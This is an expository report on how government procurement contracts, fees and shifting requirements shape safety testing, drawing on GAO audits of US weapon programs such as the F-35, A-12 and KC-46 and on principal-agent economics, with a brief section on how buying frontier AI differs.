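# How procurement incentives shape safety assurance for AI bought by governments

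## How governments buy software and check that it works

Government procurement is how public bodies buy goods and services from suppliers. When they buy software that could harm people if it fails, they also need safety assurance, which is evidence that the system is safe for its intended use, in a form that someone other than its maker can judge. Producing this evidence takes time and money, and the contract largely determines who spends them. It also determines who may see the test results and whether the supplier gains more by testing longer or by delivering sooner.

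Governments now use the same process to buy frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. These purchases are recent, so the longer record is on older software. Much of that record covers software in American weapons, because the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has reported every year for more than two decades on the Department of Defense's (DOD's) most expensive weapon programs.

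### The parties and what rewards them

A program office is the team inside a department that runs a single purchase. Its staff write the requirement, choose the supplier, manage the budget and answer for cost and schedule. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a retrospective on weapon buying since 1990, describes incentives for officials to spend heavily before they have proof that a system works. They must secure funding years ahead, before anyone understands the program well, and money they have not committed may go to another program. They therefore have reason to sign large development contracts early, and DOD often counts money spent as success, whether or not anything usable has reached the field.

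A supplier is paid for meeting the terms of its contract, which may differ from what the buyer wanted. GAO found that DOD paid F-35 contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to encourage on-time delivery, but the terms let the contractor deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still collect part of the fee. The supplier's engineers also tend to learn of faults in a system before the buyer does. Reporting a fault before delivery can delay the company's work and reduce its fee, while the buyer may have to pay for a fault that surfaces afterwards.

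Users are the soldiers, analysts or caseworkers who will work with the system. They rarely have a say in the contract, even though they must keep using aging equipment when delivery is late and deal with faults when it is rushed.

DOD divides testing among several bodies. Each military department has its own test organizations, which plan and run tests with program offices and contractors. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing from outside the program offices, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of all major programs (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025). Testers outside the program have no delivery date to meet, but program officials often cite problems found in testing as the reason for their delays. GAO instead called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it tends to expose plans that were unrealistic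 from the start. DOT&E made large staff cuts in 2025, and GAO reported in June 2026 that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

Auditors have no role in the purchase itself, and they can recommend changes but cannot order them. GAO has made hundreds of recommendations on weapon buying, many of which DOD has not carried out.

### One purchase, from requirement to fielding

The US Air Force plans to replace the radar on all 76 of its B-52H bombers, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes the program in enough detail to follow it through the usual stages.

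The purchase began with requirements, the buyer's statement of what the system must do. The Air Force set all of them, including 25 radar capabilities, before development started. At this stage, the safety evidence is the buyer's own analysis of what could go wrong and how bad it would be. If officials leave a hazard out of the requirements, the supplier may have no contractual duty to test for it.

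In the next stage, solicitation, the buyer publishes a request for proposals and companies bid. Bids contain the first assurance claims. An assurance claim is a supplier's statement to the buyer, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe or fit for a stated use. For instance, a bidder might state that a radar's software cannot freeze the navigation display in flight, and attach test logs from another aircraft. A safety case ties many claims together into a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. This structure lets a reader look for the weak claim. Because safety depends on use and conditions, logs from a fighter support a claim about a bomber only if someone shows that the two aircraft are alike in the relevant respects.

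The type of contract a government awards determines who pays when the work runs over budget. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier bears any overrun. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the buyer repays the supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. According to *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems* (2018), by the Defense Science Board, an expert panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, DOD tends to develop complex weapons on cost-reimbursement terms and often switches to fixed prices for production. For example, Boeing is developing the B-52 radar under a contract that repays its costs and adds an incentive fee. Boeing's KC-46A tanker aircraft was an exception, because its development contract capped what the government could owe and left Boeing to absorb the rest. The type of contract affects how much testing a supplier can afford to do.

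Contractors and government testers carry out developmental testing during the engineering work, to find faults while there is still time to fix them. This testing produces much of the safety evidence, often in the supplier's laboratories and on the supplier's equipment. Test officials in some program offices run tests themselves, while those in others review the contractor's data and depend on what the contract entitles them to see. To support long-term maintenance, the Defense Science Board recommended that suppliers deliver their test files and results at each production milestone or place them in escrow, and that buyers favor bidders whose software the government could rebuild and retest on its own.

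Boeing has finished the initial test software for the B-52's new radar and delivered the first fully modified test aircraft, but the Air Force plans to decide on production after very little flight testing. Program officials say the risk is acceptable because the radar is a mature design already used on some fighters and the old radar badly needs replacing. GAO is less sure, because its earlier audits found that programs that began production after limited testing of the complete system often needed costly rework. The radar's use on fighters is good evidence about the radar itself, but much weaker evidence about how its software will work with the bomber's. Program officials themselves rate that software integration as a moderate risk.

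Operational testing checks whether a system works for its purpose when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. Government testers run the tests, so the government holds the results. DOD has traditionally tested units from the first small production run, so the evidence closest to real use arrives after production has begun and the buyer has committed a good deal of money.

A delivery must pass an acceptance test before the buyer accepts it and pays. The test only compares the delivery with the contract's specification, so a system can pass and still fail its users if the specification was wrong or has gone out of date. Once the system is in use, new evidence comes from fault reports and incidents. Users see these first, so the support contract has to specify how the program office, the testers and the supplier will all learn of them.

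### What auditors have found

In the United States, GAO audits for Congress, and inspectors general inside the large departments audit for both Congress and the department head. The National Audit Office does similar work for the British Parliament. Auditors read program documents, interview officials, visit sites and usually show a draft to the department before they publish. GAO's 2026 annual assessment, which federal law requires, covered 104 costly weapon programs. GAO sent a questionnaire to 72 programs and printed the comments of program offices next to its own findings.

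GAO concluded in its June 2026 retrospective that DOD's costliest programs have wasted billions of dollars since 1990 and often failed to deliver anything usable. Major programs are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability. The Army has tried three times since 2018 to acquire augmented-reality headsets for close combat. The nearly 10,000 headsets from the first two versions fell short of soldiers' needs and will go into storage. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a new ground control system for GPS satellites, which was largely software, after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion.

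GAO's explanation is partly that programs pass their early reviews on paperwork and optimistic assumptions, with little proof from a working product. When the assumptions fail, the department buys fewer units, drops promised functions or accepts deficient systems years late. These findings concern cost, time and capability, so they bear on safety only indirectly. The retrospective does not count accidents, and a late program is not necessarily unsafe, but a department that lets programs proceed without proof that they work may well be as lenient about proof that they are safe.

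Most of this was already known before 2026. A Defense Science Board (1987) task force, led by the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, judged that the main problems of military software were managerial rather than technical. It objected to writing a complete specification and then building to it, because designers and users can settle the requirements only by trying out prototypes together. It also noted that most recommendations from earlier studies had not been carried out. In 2018 the Defense Science Board found that programs were apparently still suffering from the same software problems as over the previous two decades, and that software drove the risk in about 60 percent of acquisition programs. It urged DOD to adopt iterative development, in which programmers write software in small pieces, test it every night and show it to users every few weeks. The traditional method leaves testing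 of the whole system to the end.

A year later, McQuade, Murray and colleagues (2019) published *Software Is Never Done*, a study that Congress had ordered from the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory panel. They listed 37 years of such reports and remarked that the 1987 one "pretty much said it all". They also quoted a finding from 2000 that DOD had carried out very few of 134 earlier recommendations. Their explanation again concerns rewards. Middle managers in the department learned their trade under rules made for hardware and have little reason to take on the unknown risks of a new method. Congress often believed that it had already granted the flexibility that DOD kept asking for.

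The panels' agreement is some evidence for iterative development, but weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests, because the later panels had read the earlier reports. The 2018 Board also admitted that no authoritative study had shown iterative development to be superior, since building a large system twice to compare methods would cost too much.

The audits have weaknesses too. Auditors tend to examine troubled programs. GAO limits this bias in its annual assessment by picking programs by cost and stage of development, but it wrote the retrospective for a congressional roundtable on waste and focused it on failures. The retrospective also relies mainly on GAO's own reports since 2022, although its main finding goes back to 1990. And auditors rarely have a comparison group. GAO measures DOD against the practices of 14 leading companies, which it chose partly for their reputation,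 innovation and financial success, so the comparison leaves out firms that followed the same practices and failed.

Causes are even harder to establish, because auditors rely on documents and on interviews with people who have a stake in the answer. DOD and the Navy complained that GAO's 2025 report on weapon testing unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and revised the text to point to a combination of factors. The Defense Science Board called GAO's conclusions often misleading because GAO's annual reports compare a program's total cost and schedule with earlier estimates, a poor measure for software that stays in development throughout its life. The Board advises DOD, which GAO audits, so its criticism calls for some caution, but its point about software seems right. The record is better evidence of how testing lost out in particular programs than of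 how often this happens or how the same programs would have fared under a different contract.

### How frontier AI differs from a weapon's software

Governments usually buy frontier AI as a service. The model runs on computers operated by the supplier or a cloud company, and the supplier can adjust or replace it whenever the contract allows. A buyer can test, accept and keep a weapon's software, but users of an AI service may get a different version a month after the acceptance test. DOD has experience buying services whose software keeps changing. According to the Defense Science Board, when DOD buys rocket launches from SpaceX, the company may develop its hardware and software as it sees fit, provided it remains certified for launch.

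Companies also build frontier models for other customers. A government buyer therefore gets a finished product and can't write tests into the contract before the engineers start work, as a program office can when it orders a radar. The supplier already holds much of the safety evidence, which covers the uses the supplier had in mind. The government also has less bargaining power. By 1987, the civilian market for purchased software was already more than ten times the size of DOD's, and the Defense Science Board concluded that DOD could no longer impose its own standards on civilian firms, as it had once done with the programming language COBOL.

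Reviewers can't determine how a frontier model will behave by reading its code. Programmers write a radar's software as instructions, which reviewers can inspect line by line, and engineers can usually trace a fault to the lines responsible. A frontier model gets its behavior from training, which automatically adjusts billions of numbers in response to data. McQuade and colleagues observed in 2019 that data matters more than code in such systems, and that training errors are very different from programming errors. The 2018 Board had already recommended independent verification for machine learning and research into how to do it. Testers of a frontier model mostly have to run it and observe what it does, and good answers in testing are evidence about similar requests but not necessarily about different ones.

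## How payment terms reward delivery over testing

Testing a system repeatedly takes engineers' time, and the supplier has to decide how much to spend. Government contracts usually tie payment to things an official can see, such as a finished feature, a completed review or a delivered aircraft. Thorough testing gives the official much less to see, and a well-tested system can look the same as a poorly tested one on the day of delivery.

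### Effort follows the money

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. In the standard models, the agent had a single task, so a stronger reward for results meant more work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent with several tasks. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such plans feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing in order to focus on the basic skills on the exam.

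In the model, the agent receives a fixed sum F plus a rate for each measured result. With two tasks, pay is F + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where each x is a noisy signal of the effort spent on that task. Suppose the agent can move hours freely between the tasks and cares only about the total hours worked. The agent will then work on both tasks only if a₁ equals a₂, because otherwise moving an hour to the task with the higher rate would earn more. If the principal has no usable measure of the second task, a₂ is zero, and the agent will put all the effort into the first task whenever a₁ is positive.

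A buyer who needs both measurable and unmeasurable work done does best to pay a fixed sum, with no bonus for either. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home-remodeling job in which the owner can measure the contractor's punctuality but not attention to detail. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, but it requires that the job be worthless without the unmeasured work and that the contractor be willing to put in some effort without a bonus.

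Suppose a supplier has 100 engineering hours to divide between building features and testing them, and each feature takes five hours to build. The system's value to the buyer is $40 times the feature hours times the testing hours, so untested features are worth nothing and the best split is 50 hours of each. The buyer can count features but cannot tell good testing from bad. It could offer a flat price of $60,000, or $20,000 plus $4,000 for each finished feature.

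| Hours on features | Hours on testing | Value to the buyer | Flat price | Price with feature bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 80 | 20 | $64,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 |
| 100 | 0 | $0 | $60,000 | $100,000 |

The two contracts cost the same if the supplier splits its time evenly. With a flat price, it has no reason to do anything else, because it collects $60,000 for 100 hours of work however it divides them. With the bonus, it earns another $4,000 for every five hours it moves from testing to building features. A supplier that maximizes its payment builds 20 features, tests none of them and collects $100,000 for a worthless system.

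The buyer could also pay $400 for each test. If an engineer can run two routine tests in an hour, routine testing earns the supplier $800 an hour, the same as building features. But a test that looks for an unusual failure might take four hours to design and run, so it earns only $100 an hour, and the supplier will run routine tests instead.

Fining the supplier for accidents has a different weakness. Serious accidents are rare, so the fine would have to be very large. If skipping 50 hours of testing earns the supplier $40,000 in feature bonuses and raises the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 2 percent, only a fine of more than $4 million would deter it, and the whole contract was meant to cost $60,000. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best rate of reward falls as the measure gets noisier, because the agent wants compensation for pay that depends on luck.

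They also concluded that an employer with two agents should give the easily measured tasks to one, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to the other, with weaker incentives. This is an argument for testers whose pay does not depend on delivery.

### Cheaper work that still meets the contract

The example fixed the supplier's hours at 100, but a supplier paid a flat price can also work fewer hours and keep the savings. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models such cost cutting to ask which services a government should buy and which it should provide itself. Its main case is prisons. A contractor can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The cut does not breach the contract, because no contract can cover every aspect of quality.

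For society, cost cutting should stop when another dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar after subtracting the value of the lost quality, or c′(e) − b′(e) = 1. The contractor does not pay for lost quality, so it cuts costs further, until c′(e) = 1. It also has too little reason to improve quality, because it must negotiate a higher price afterwards and, in the model, keeps only half of the gain.

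If an engineering hour costs the supplier $500, 100 hours cost $50,000 and leave a profit of $10,000 on the flat price. By dropping 30 of the 50 testing hours, the supplier saves $15,000. The system's value falls from $100,000 to $40,000, so the buyer loses four times what the supplier saves. Hart and colleagues assumed that cost cutting never does more damage than it saves, although they noted that it could. Their model may therefore understate the problem of skipped safety tests.

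They thought weapons were a favorable case for private suppliers because a contract can specify precisely how a weapon must perform. That is convincing for range or speed, which a buyer can measure in a few trials. It is less convincing for the absence of rare software faults, and even less so for the behavior of a frontier AI model.

Even a clear contract term has to be enforced. Hart and colleagues cite a 1995 federal report on a private immigration detention center in New Jersey, where the government agency had not done all it could to enforce its contract with the operator, ESMOR. ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with the government officials working on the premises, and had encouraged the agency to reassign an officer who complained.

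### Who pays for a surprise

Hart and colleagues' model leaves out contracts that repay the contractor's costs. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) compares these with fixed-price contracts, drawing on private construction. Before signing, a buyer can spend money on a more complete design, which leaves less to change later. A fixed price gives the builder a strong reason to hold down costs, but changing the work means renegotiating the price. Repaying costs weakens that reason and makes changes easier. In the model, repaying costs is the better choice when a project is more complex. In an earlier version (Bajari and Tadelis, 1999), it is also the better choice when finishing sooner is worth more.

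Their model is about what the buyer pays, not safety, but it is relevant to testing because tests often show that a design needs to change. Under a fixed price, the parties may have to argue over whether the fault breaches the contract or the buyer is asking for something new. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the supplier can start on the repair and bill the buyer for the work.

When the buyer repays costs, the supplier also saves nothing by skipping tests, and Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole that explains cost-reimbursement contracts partly by buyers' concern for quality. But testing can still be cut if the buyer doesn't have the money for it. Suppose that the features take 70 hours to build instead of 50. Under a fixed price, the supplier can give up its $10,000 profit or cut testing from 50 hours to 30. Under cost reimbursement,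 the supplier loses nothing by testing in full, but the program office must find another $10,000 or order the same cut. The decision to cut testing is then made by a government official instead of a company manager.

### Fees that barely depended on results

On a cost-reimbursement contract, the supplier's profit comes from the fee. DOD often uses an award fee, where officials judge the supplier's work, typically every six months, and decide how much of a pool of money to pay out. In principle, they could use this fee to reward careful testing.

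GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined how DOD used award and incentive fees. GAO randomly sampled 93 of the 597 contracts that were active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003, had award or incentive fees, and included at least one action worth $10 million or more. It reviewed the contract files and gave the officials in charge a standard questionnaire. From the sample, GAO estimated that the median award-fee contract had paid 90 percent of the available fee, and that award fees totaled about $8 billion, give or take 25 percent. Suppliers received 70 percent or less of the fee in only 9 percent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

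About half of the award-fee contracts gave contractors another chance at fees they had failed to earn, moving an estimated $669 million into later periods. Four troubled programs had paid their main contractors $1.7 billion in award fees. One of them, a missile-warning satellite system, paid 74 percent of the available fee even though its development cost had nearly doubled. The Joint Strike Fighter, now called the F-35, was 30 percent over its development budget, but its contractors could still earn the whole fee pool. Congress later cut that program's budget by almost $65 million in one year because the program had carried forward unpaid fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*.

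A fee that officials almost always pay in full resembles the fixed sum in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It neither draws engineers away from testing nor rewards them for it. The criteria for the fee mattered more. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, $28 million, depended on management, including how responsive the company was to officials, how good its contract proposals were and whether it delivered required data on time. A company can do well on all of these even if its product has serious faults.

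Officials told GAO that fees had improved performance on an estimated 77 percent of the contracts. They said award fees drew more attention from company managers, even when the program did not get the results it wanted. DOD had not collected data that could show whether the fees improved performance. Earlier research had found that incentive fees did little to control costs, partly because companies often care more about winning future contracts. GAO's audit shows that DOD rarely used its main financial leverage over these suppliers, but it measured cost, schedule and capability, so it does not show how much testing the fees displaced.

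The Airborne Laser, a missile-defense aircraft, was an exception. Its contractor had received 95 percent of the available award fee despite delays and rising costs. In 2002 DOD rewrote the plan so that the fee depended on a successful demonstration of the system by December 2004. The contractor missed the goal and received none of the $73.6 million fee.

### Paying for late aircraft

An incentive fee follows a formula written into the contract, which leaves officials less discretion, but the formula still has to reward the right thing. The F-35 contract let Lockheed Martin collect part of its on-time fee for aircraft up to 60 days late. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that the company delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 the year before.

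The main cause was an unfinished upgrade to the aircraft's computers and software. Test pilots found that the new software did not start reliably. In July 2024 DOD began to accept aircraft that could fly but could not be used in combat, partly because more than 100 might otherwise have been parked at the factory. The overlap between production and testing, which a later section examines, contributed to this.

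When officials saw that Lockheed Martin would earn almost none of the on-time fee for aircraft from later production lots, they changed the contract to redirect the money. More than $100 million went to improving the company's software laboratories, and more than $100 million to repairs, hardware and test stands for the upgrade. Officials blamed the delays partly on problems in these areas, so DOD paid extra for capacity that the delivery fee had not led the company to build in time. GAO did not estimate how much sooner the company would have finished the software with better laboratories. It criticized the change for giving the company a second chance at money it had failed to earn.

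The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, had a different fee formula, which rewarded passing quality tests and keeping assembly hours down, and deducted money for late delivery. The company did well on the tests and the hours, but in 2024 all 123 of its engines were late. The deductions came to more than $10 million across three production lots, but the company still earned tens of millions of dollars in fees. This fits the multitask model fairly well, because the company performed well on the tasks that paid most. Parts shortages also delayed the engines, so the fee does not fully explain the late deliveries.

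### The A-12 and the cost of reporting bad news

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth bomber for its aircraft carriers, under a fixed-price incentive contract with a ceiling of $4.8 billion. In such a contract, the buyer and the supplier share overruns up to the ceiling, and the supplier pays for everything above it.

The A-12 contractors depended on progress payments, installments the buyer pays while work is under way. An official estimate that the program would go over budget would have reduced those payments. The Navy lawyer who led the later inquiry said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* that the pressure for cash "would create an incentive to be optimistic". The companies stood to lose money as soon as they reported a problem, long before they would have to pay for the problem itself.

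In December 1989 the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, ordered a review of four aircraft programs. The Pentagon's cost analysts had never seen the A-12's figures, because the program was highly classified. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026), an account by a former member of the analysts' office, reports that they gained access on March 26, 1990, and that the office's head, Gary Christle, soon estimated that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion. The Navy and both companies were still forecasting that costs would stay below it.

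John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, heard Christle's estimate on April 4 and called the companies on April 13. General Dynamics said that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, an amount the companies could absorb. McDonnell Douglas said costs would not exceed the ceiling. On April 26 Cheney told Congress that development would finish within the ceiling. On June 1, according to GAO's *Navy A-12* (1990), the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be much later than planned, the overrun was more than they could absorb, and the aircraft would miss some of its specifications.

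The Navy's investigators interviewed those involved under oath. By Abba's account, they found that both companies had excellent systems for tracking costs and that the analysts had read the figures correctly, but no manager had relied on the analysts' reports. One admiral had suppressed the bad cost figures to avoid distracting a senior Navy official from approving the next stage. Abba worked for Christle and admired him, so his description of the office may be generous. GAO's summary supports the outline of his account, reporting that the investigation found the Navy and the Secretary's office negligent and that the Navy removed three senior officers.

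The suppressed figures concerned costs, and the A-12 never flew, so the case is only indirect evidence about safety testing. Still, officials who hold back cost estimates to protect a program have the same reason to hold back bad test results. Secrecy made matters worse by keeping the cost analysts out until the program was two years old. The ceiling may also have made the warning seem less urgent, since the companies were nominally responsible for paying any excess.

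Cheney canceled the A-12 in January 1991. GAO's *Naval Aviation*, published that July, reported that the Navy had paid $1.33 billion for six design and management reviews. The Navy had made another $1.35 billion in progress payments for work it had not accepted, and it demanded that money back. AIN's *20-Year Legal Battle Over Canceled A-12 Ends* (2014) reported that, after more than two decades in court, General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, each agreed to provide $200 million in goods and services. GAO's follow-up audit, *Defense Contracting* (1992), found that the officials who approved progress payments on the contracts it reviewed had not routinely checked the latest signs of overruns.

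### The KC-46 and faults left for later

Boeing signed a fixed-price incentive contract in 2011 to develop the KC-46 tanker, with a ceiling of $4.9 billion. It has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the program. The Air Force accepted the first tanker in January 2019, knowing it had serious faults. One was in the remote vision system, the cameras and screens that an operator uses to steer the refueling boom. In some lighting, the operator could scrape the receiving aircraft without noticing.

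Because the price was fixed, Boeing agreed to redesign the vision system at its own expense, but in 2025 the Air Force did not expect the new version until 2027. The boom was also too stiff for some lighter aircraft, such as the A-10. The Air Force agreed to pay for that repair because the boom met the specification the Air Force had approved. Testing had found both faults before the first delivery, but crews still had to fly with them.

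When a supplier cannot afford its losses, a government that needs both the product and the company cannot easily refuse a delivery, whatever the contract allows. In the 1960s Lockheed won the contract for the C-5 transport aircraft with a bid of $1.9 billion. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Lu (2012), in *Fixed-Price Development Contracts*, recount that the Air Force soon projected an overrun of more than $2 billion and realized that Lockheed was close to bankruptcy. In 1969 the Air Force accepted the first aircraft with many known deficiencies. Two years later it replaced the contract, and Lockheed accepted a loss of $200 million, more than half of its net worth.

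### Where a fixed price works

US policy has alternated between favoring and discouraging fixed-price contracts. Large overruns on cost-reimbursement contracts in the 1950s led DOD to use fixed prices for whole programs in the 1960s. In 1988 Congress barred fixed-price contracts of more than $10 million for developing major systems, and in 2009 the Obama administration told DOD to use fixed prices more. Gansler and colleagues concluded that fixed prices are poorly suited to developing major weapons. But they studied three troubled programs without comparing them to similar programs under other payment terms. GAO's 2005 audit included cost-reimbursement programs that did just as badly. Gansler and colleagues also called the argument over contract type a distraction from deeper problems, such as unrealistic estimates.

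Because the KC-46 contract had a fixed price, Boeing's shareholders carried billions of dollars in losses that taxpayers would otherwise have paid. A fixed price also gives a supplier good reason to test early, when repairs are cheap, because it must pay for them itself. That reason is strong for faults that the acceptance test is sure to expose, but much weaker for faults that might surface years later or that the specification does not mention.

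Fixed prices also work well when both sides know what the work involves. Gansler and colleagues note that DOD already spends most of its acquisition money on fixed-price contracts for set quantities of products, usually with good results. GAO found something similar with cost targets. Officials buying an early production run of the Patriot PAC-3 missile saved $42 million under an incentive fee, which they credited to a cost model developed on the previous contract.

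A fixed price suits a subscription to a frontier AI model already on the market. Finding out whether the model is safe for a new government use is more like development, since nobody knows at the start how many faults will turn up or how long they will take to fix. If one fixed price covers both, the supplier pays for every extra hour of testing.

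## How changing requirements undo tests already passed

Any payment for testing depends on what the contract says the system must do, and buyers often add to or change those requirements after signing, which is known as requirements creep. Auditors usually report it as a cause of overruns and delays. It also makes some existing test results worthless, which is harder to notice because a result that no longer applies looks the same in the file as one that does.

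### What a late change does

Suppose a buyer orders a radar that can follow 100 aircraft at once, then two years into the work asks for 200. Engineers give the tracking program more memory and a larger share of the processor, which leaves less for the program that draws the pilot's map. Testers had found that the map refreshed twice a second, but they ran that test before this change. The map may still refresh on time, but someone will have to repeat the test to find out.

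The change therefore requires two kinds of testing. Testers must check that the radar can follow 200 aircraft, and they must also do regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether what worked still works. The buyer usually expects to pay for the first kind as part of the new feature. It is less willing to pay for regression testing, because that covers features it has already paid for and believes it has. If the parties leave regression testing out of the price of the change, the test budget stays at the level set when they signed the contract.

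The test results lost to changing requirements add up quickly. Suppose a system has passed 1,000 tests, and each later change voids 3 percent of the results that are still valid. After n changes, 1,000 × 0.97ⁿ results remain valid.

| Changes since the tests | Results still valid | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 859 | 141 |
| 10 | 737 | 263 |
| 20 | 544 | 456 |
| 40 | 296 | 704 |

After 20 changes, only about 54 percent of the original evidence still applies to the system. Suppose also that the budget covers 1,200 tests, the original 1,000 and a reserve of 200, and that each change needs 10 new tests. The 20 changes use up the reserve, so the testers repeat none of the voided tests. Later changes also void about 48 of the new results. If the system passes every new test, the file at delivery holds 1,200 passes and no failures, but only about 700 of the passes apply to the delivered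 software.

Testers also have to work out which results a change has invalidated. If they cannot tell, the safe course is to repeat all 1,000 tests after each change, or 20,000 runs in total. Repeating them once, after the last change, takes only 1,000 runs, so the team has good reason to put off regression testing until the end, when little time is left before delivery.

The 3 percent is only an illustration, and real changes do not affect tests at random. If each of the 20 changes voids 30 of the 1,000 results, as many as 970 could remain valid when every change affects the same small part of the system, but only 400 would when no two changes affect the same tests. Engineers can reduce the number of voided results by keeping the parts of a system separate, but a change to software that all the parts share may void results in every part.

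### Growing, stale and vague requirements

Requirements can go wrong by growing, but they can also become outdated if a buyer fixes them too early and the threat, the technology or the users' work changes before the system arrives. Outdated requirements don't invalidate earlier test results, so the system can still pass its acceptance test. In its 2026 retrospective, GAO criticized DOD for regularly locking in a product's cost, schedule and performance at the start. The leading companies GAO had studied reviewed all of these, along with users' needs, at least every six months.

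Other requirements are too vague to test. If a contract asks for a display that is "easy to read", testers cannot say whether it passes until someone decides what counts as easy. A late decision has much the same effect as a new requirement, because engineers may have guessed differently when they built the display.

These faults need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse. Freezing requirements stops them from growing, but it also keeps stale and vague ones in place. Staleness can also lead to growth. For example, the Air Force planned the F-22 fighter, once called the F/A-22, for combat against other aircraft and later added attacks on ground targets.

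### Five programs compared

In 2004, GAO audited five weapon programs that depended heavily on software. Two of them, the Tactical Tomahawk missile and an upgrade to the F/A-18 C/D fighter's flight software, worked out their requirements in detail before starting and controlled later changes. F/A-18 officials analyzed how each proposed change would affect cost, schedule and performance. Requirements grew significantly in the other three programs: the F/A-22, the Comanche helicopter and the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a set of missile-warning satellites. Officials from all three named this growth as a leading cause of the programs' problems.

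| Program | Requirements | Growth in estimated development cost | Growth in estimated development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical Tomahawk | Controlled | 7.6% | 22.4% |
| F/A-18 C/D | Controlled | 36.4% | 6.2% |
| F/A-22 | Grew | 127% | 104% |
| SBIRS | Grew | 88% | Not available |
| Comanche | Grew | 231% | 120% |

The contrast is large, but it is weak evidence that stable requirements caused the better results. GAO rated each program on whether it developed the product in modest steps, followed a disciplined process and used meaningful measurements. Tomahawk and the F/A-18 did all three and the other programs did none, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of controlling requirements. The successful programs also had easier jobs, because they improved existing weapons while the others attempted what GAO called "quantum leaps" in performance.

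DOD raised this objection at the time, complaining that GAO was blaming the troubles of complex weapons on a failure to copy makers of wireless phones and database software. GAO replied that such troubles come from trying to make a great leap in a single program without knowing how. That is a reasonable answer, but it implies that the program's ambition is the main cause and requirements growth is partly a symptom. Delay may also cause requirements growth, since a program that is late for some other reason gives the buyer more years to ask for changes.

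The percentages also cover whole programs, including their hardware. Comanche's program office had so little historical data on its software that nobody could tell how much of the cost growth came from software. F/A-22 officials agreed that changing requirements had been a problem, but they could not say how much the requirements had changed because the program had stopped tracking the growth of its software requirements after the first three years.

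Evidence from inside the programs is better. According to the F/A-22 program office, changes to requirements and design accounted for 37 percent of the critical problem reports that led to shutdowns of the aircraft's avionics, the electronics for tasks such as navigation and finding targets. That figure links change directly to failures, although it does not separate new requirements from engineers' own redesigns. On SBIRS, neither the program office nor the contractor had a process for analyzing change requests. The contractor counted new requirements and lines of code, but the program set no limit on either, so managers did not use the counts in day-to-day management.

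A group within DOD that had assessed about 50 programs since 1999 found problems with managing requirements in 87 percent of its case studies. This suggests that the five programs were not unusual, but a problem this common cannot explain why some programs did much worse than others. Uncontrolled change probably contributed to the failures, but the evidence does not show how much. Nobody in these programs seems to have counted the test results that the changes voided.

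### Building before the requirements are settled

Future Combat Systems was the most ambitious purchase the US Army had ever planned. It was meant to equip whole brigades with 14 kinds of vehicles, aircraft, robots and sensors, linked by a wireless network. Software would control about 95 percent of their functions. GAO (2010) reported that the Army had started the program in 2003 without firm requirements for the system as a whole.

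The estimated size of the software grew from 33.7 million lines of code in May 2003 to 63.8 million in January 2006 and 95.1 million in August 2007, according to GAO's 2008 audit. It later reached 114 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated*. These totals exaggerate the growth in what the Army was asking for. Army officials attributed the latest surge to operating system software, which they had greatly underestimated at the start. They preferred to count effective lines, which adjust for reused and adapted code, and said this count had been fairly stable since 2005, according to Defense One's *GAO says FCS threatened by software bloat* (2008). By GAO's figures, effective lines rose 53 percent between 2003 and 2007, from 12.8 million to 19.6 million, a large increase but much smaller than the near tripling of the total.

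GAO visited the teams working on five of the program's software packages, and all five said they had received requirements that were poorly defined or missing. iRobot was building a robot that weighed less than 30 pounds, but its requirements called for an onboard fire extinguisher and the ability to withstand a direct lightning strike. The Army and Boeing, which managed the work, had overlooked how much the robot differed from the program's other unmanned vehicles, one of which weighed two and a half tons.

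Late requirements also spread delays from one team to another. Developers were working on 52 major packages at once, all of which depended on a common layer of software that connected the programs. The developers of that layer received some requirements late, so they delivered one version late and without functions that other teams were counting on. Four of the five teams that GAO visited had postponed or dropped functions to stay on schedule, so those functions could not yet be tested. Requirements also kept changing well into design and coding, which left less time for testing.

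Secretary of Defense Robert Gates ended the program in 2009, less because of its software than because he was concerned that its new combat vehicles did not reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. The idea behind the vehicles became outdated during the six years that the software requirements kept changing, so even a complete set of valid test results might not have saved the vehicles from cancellation.

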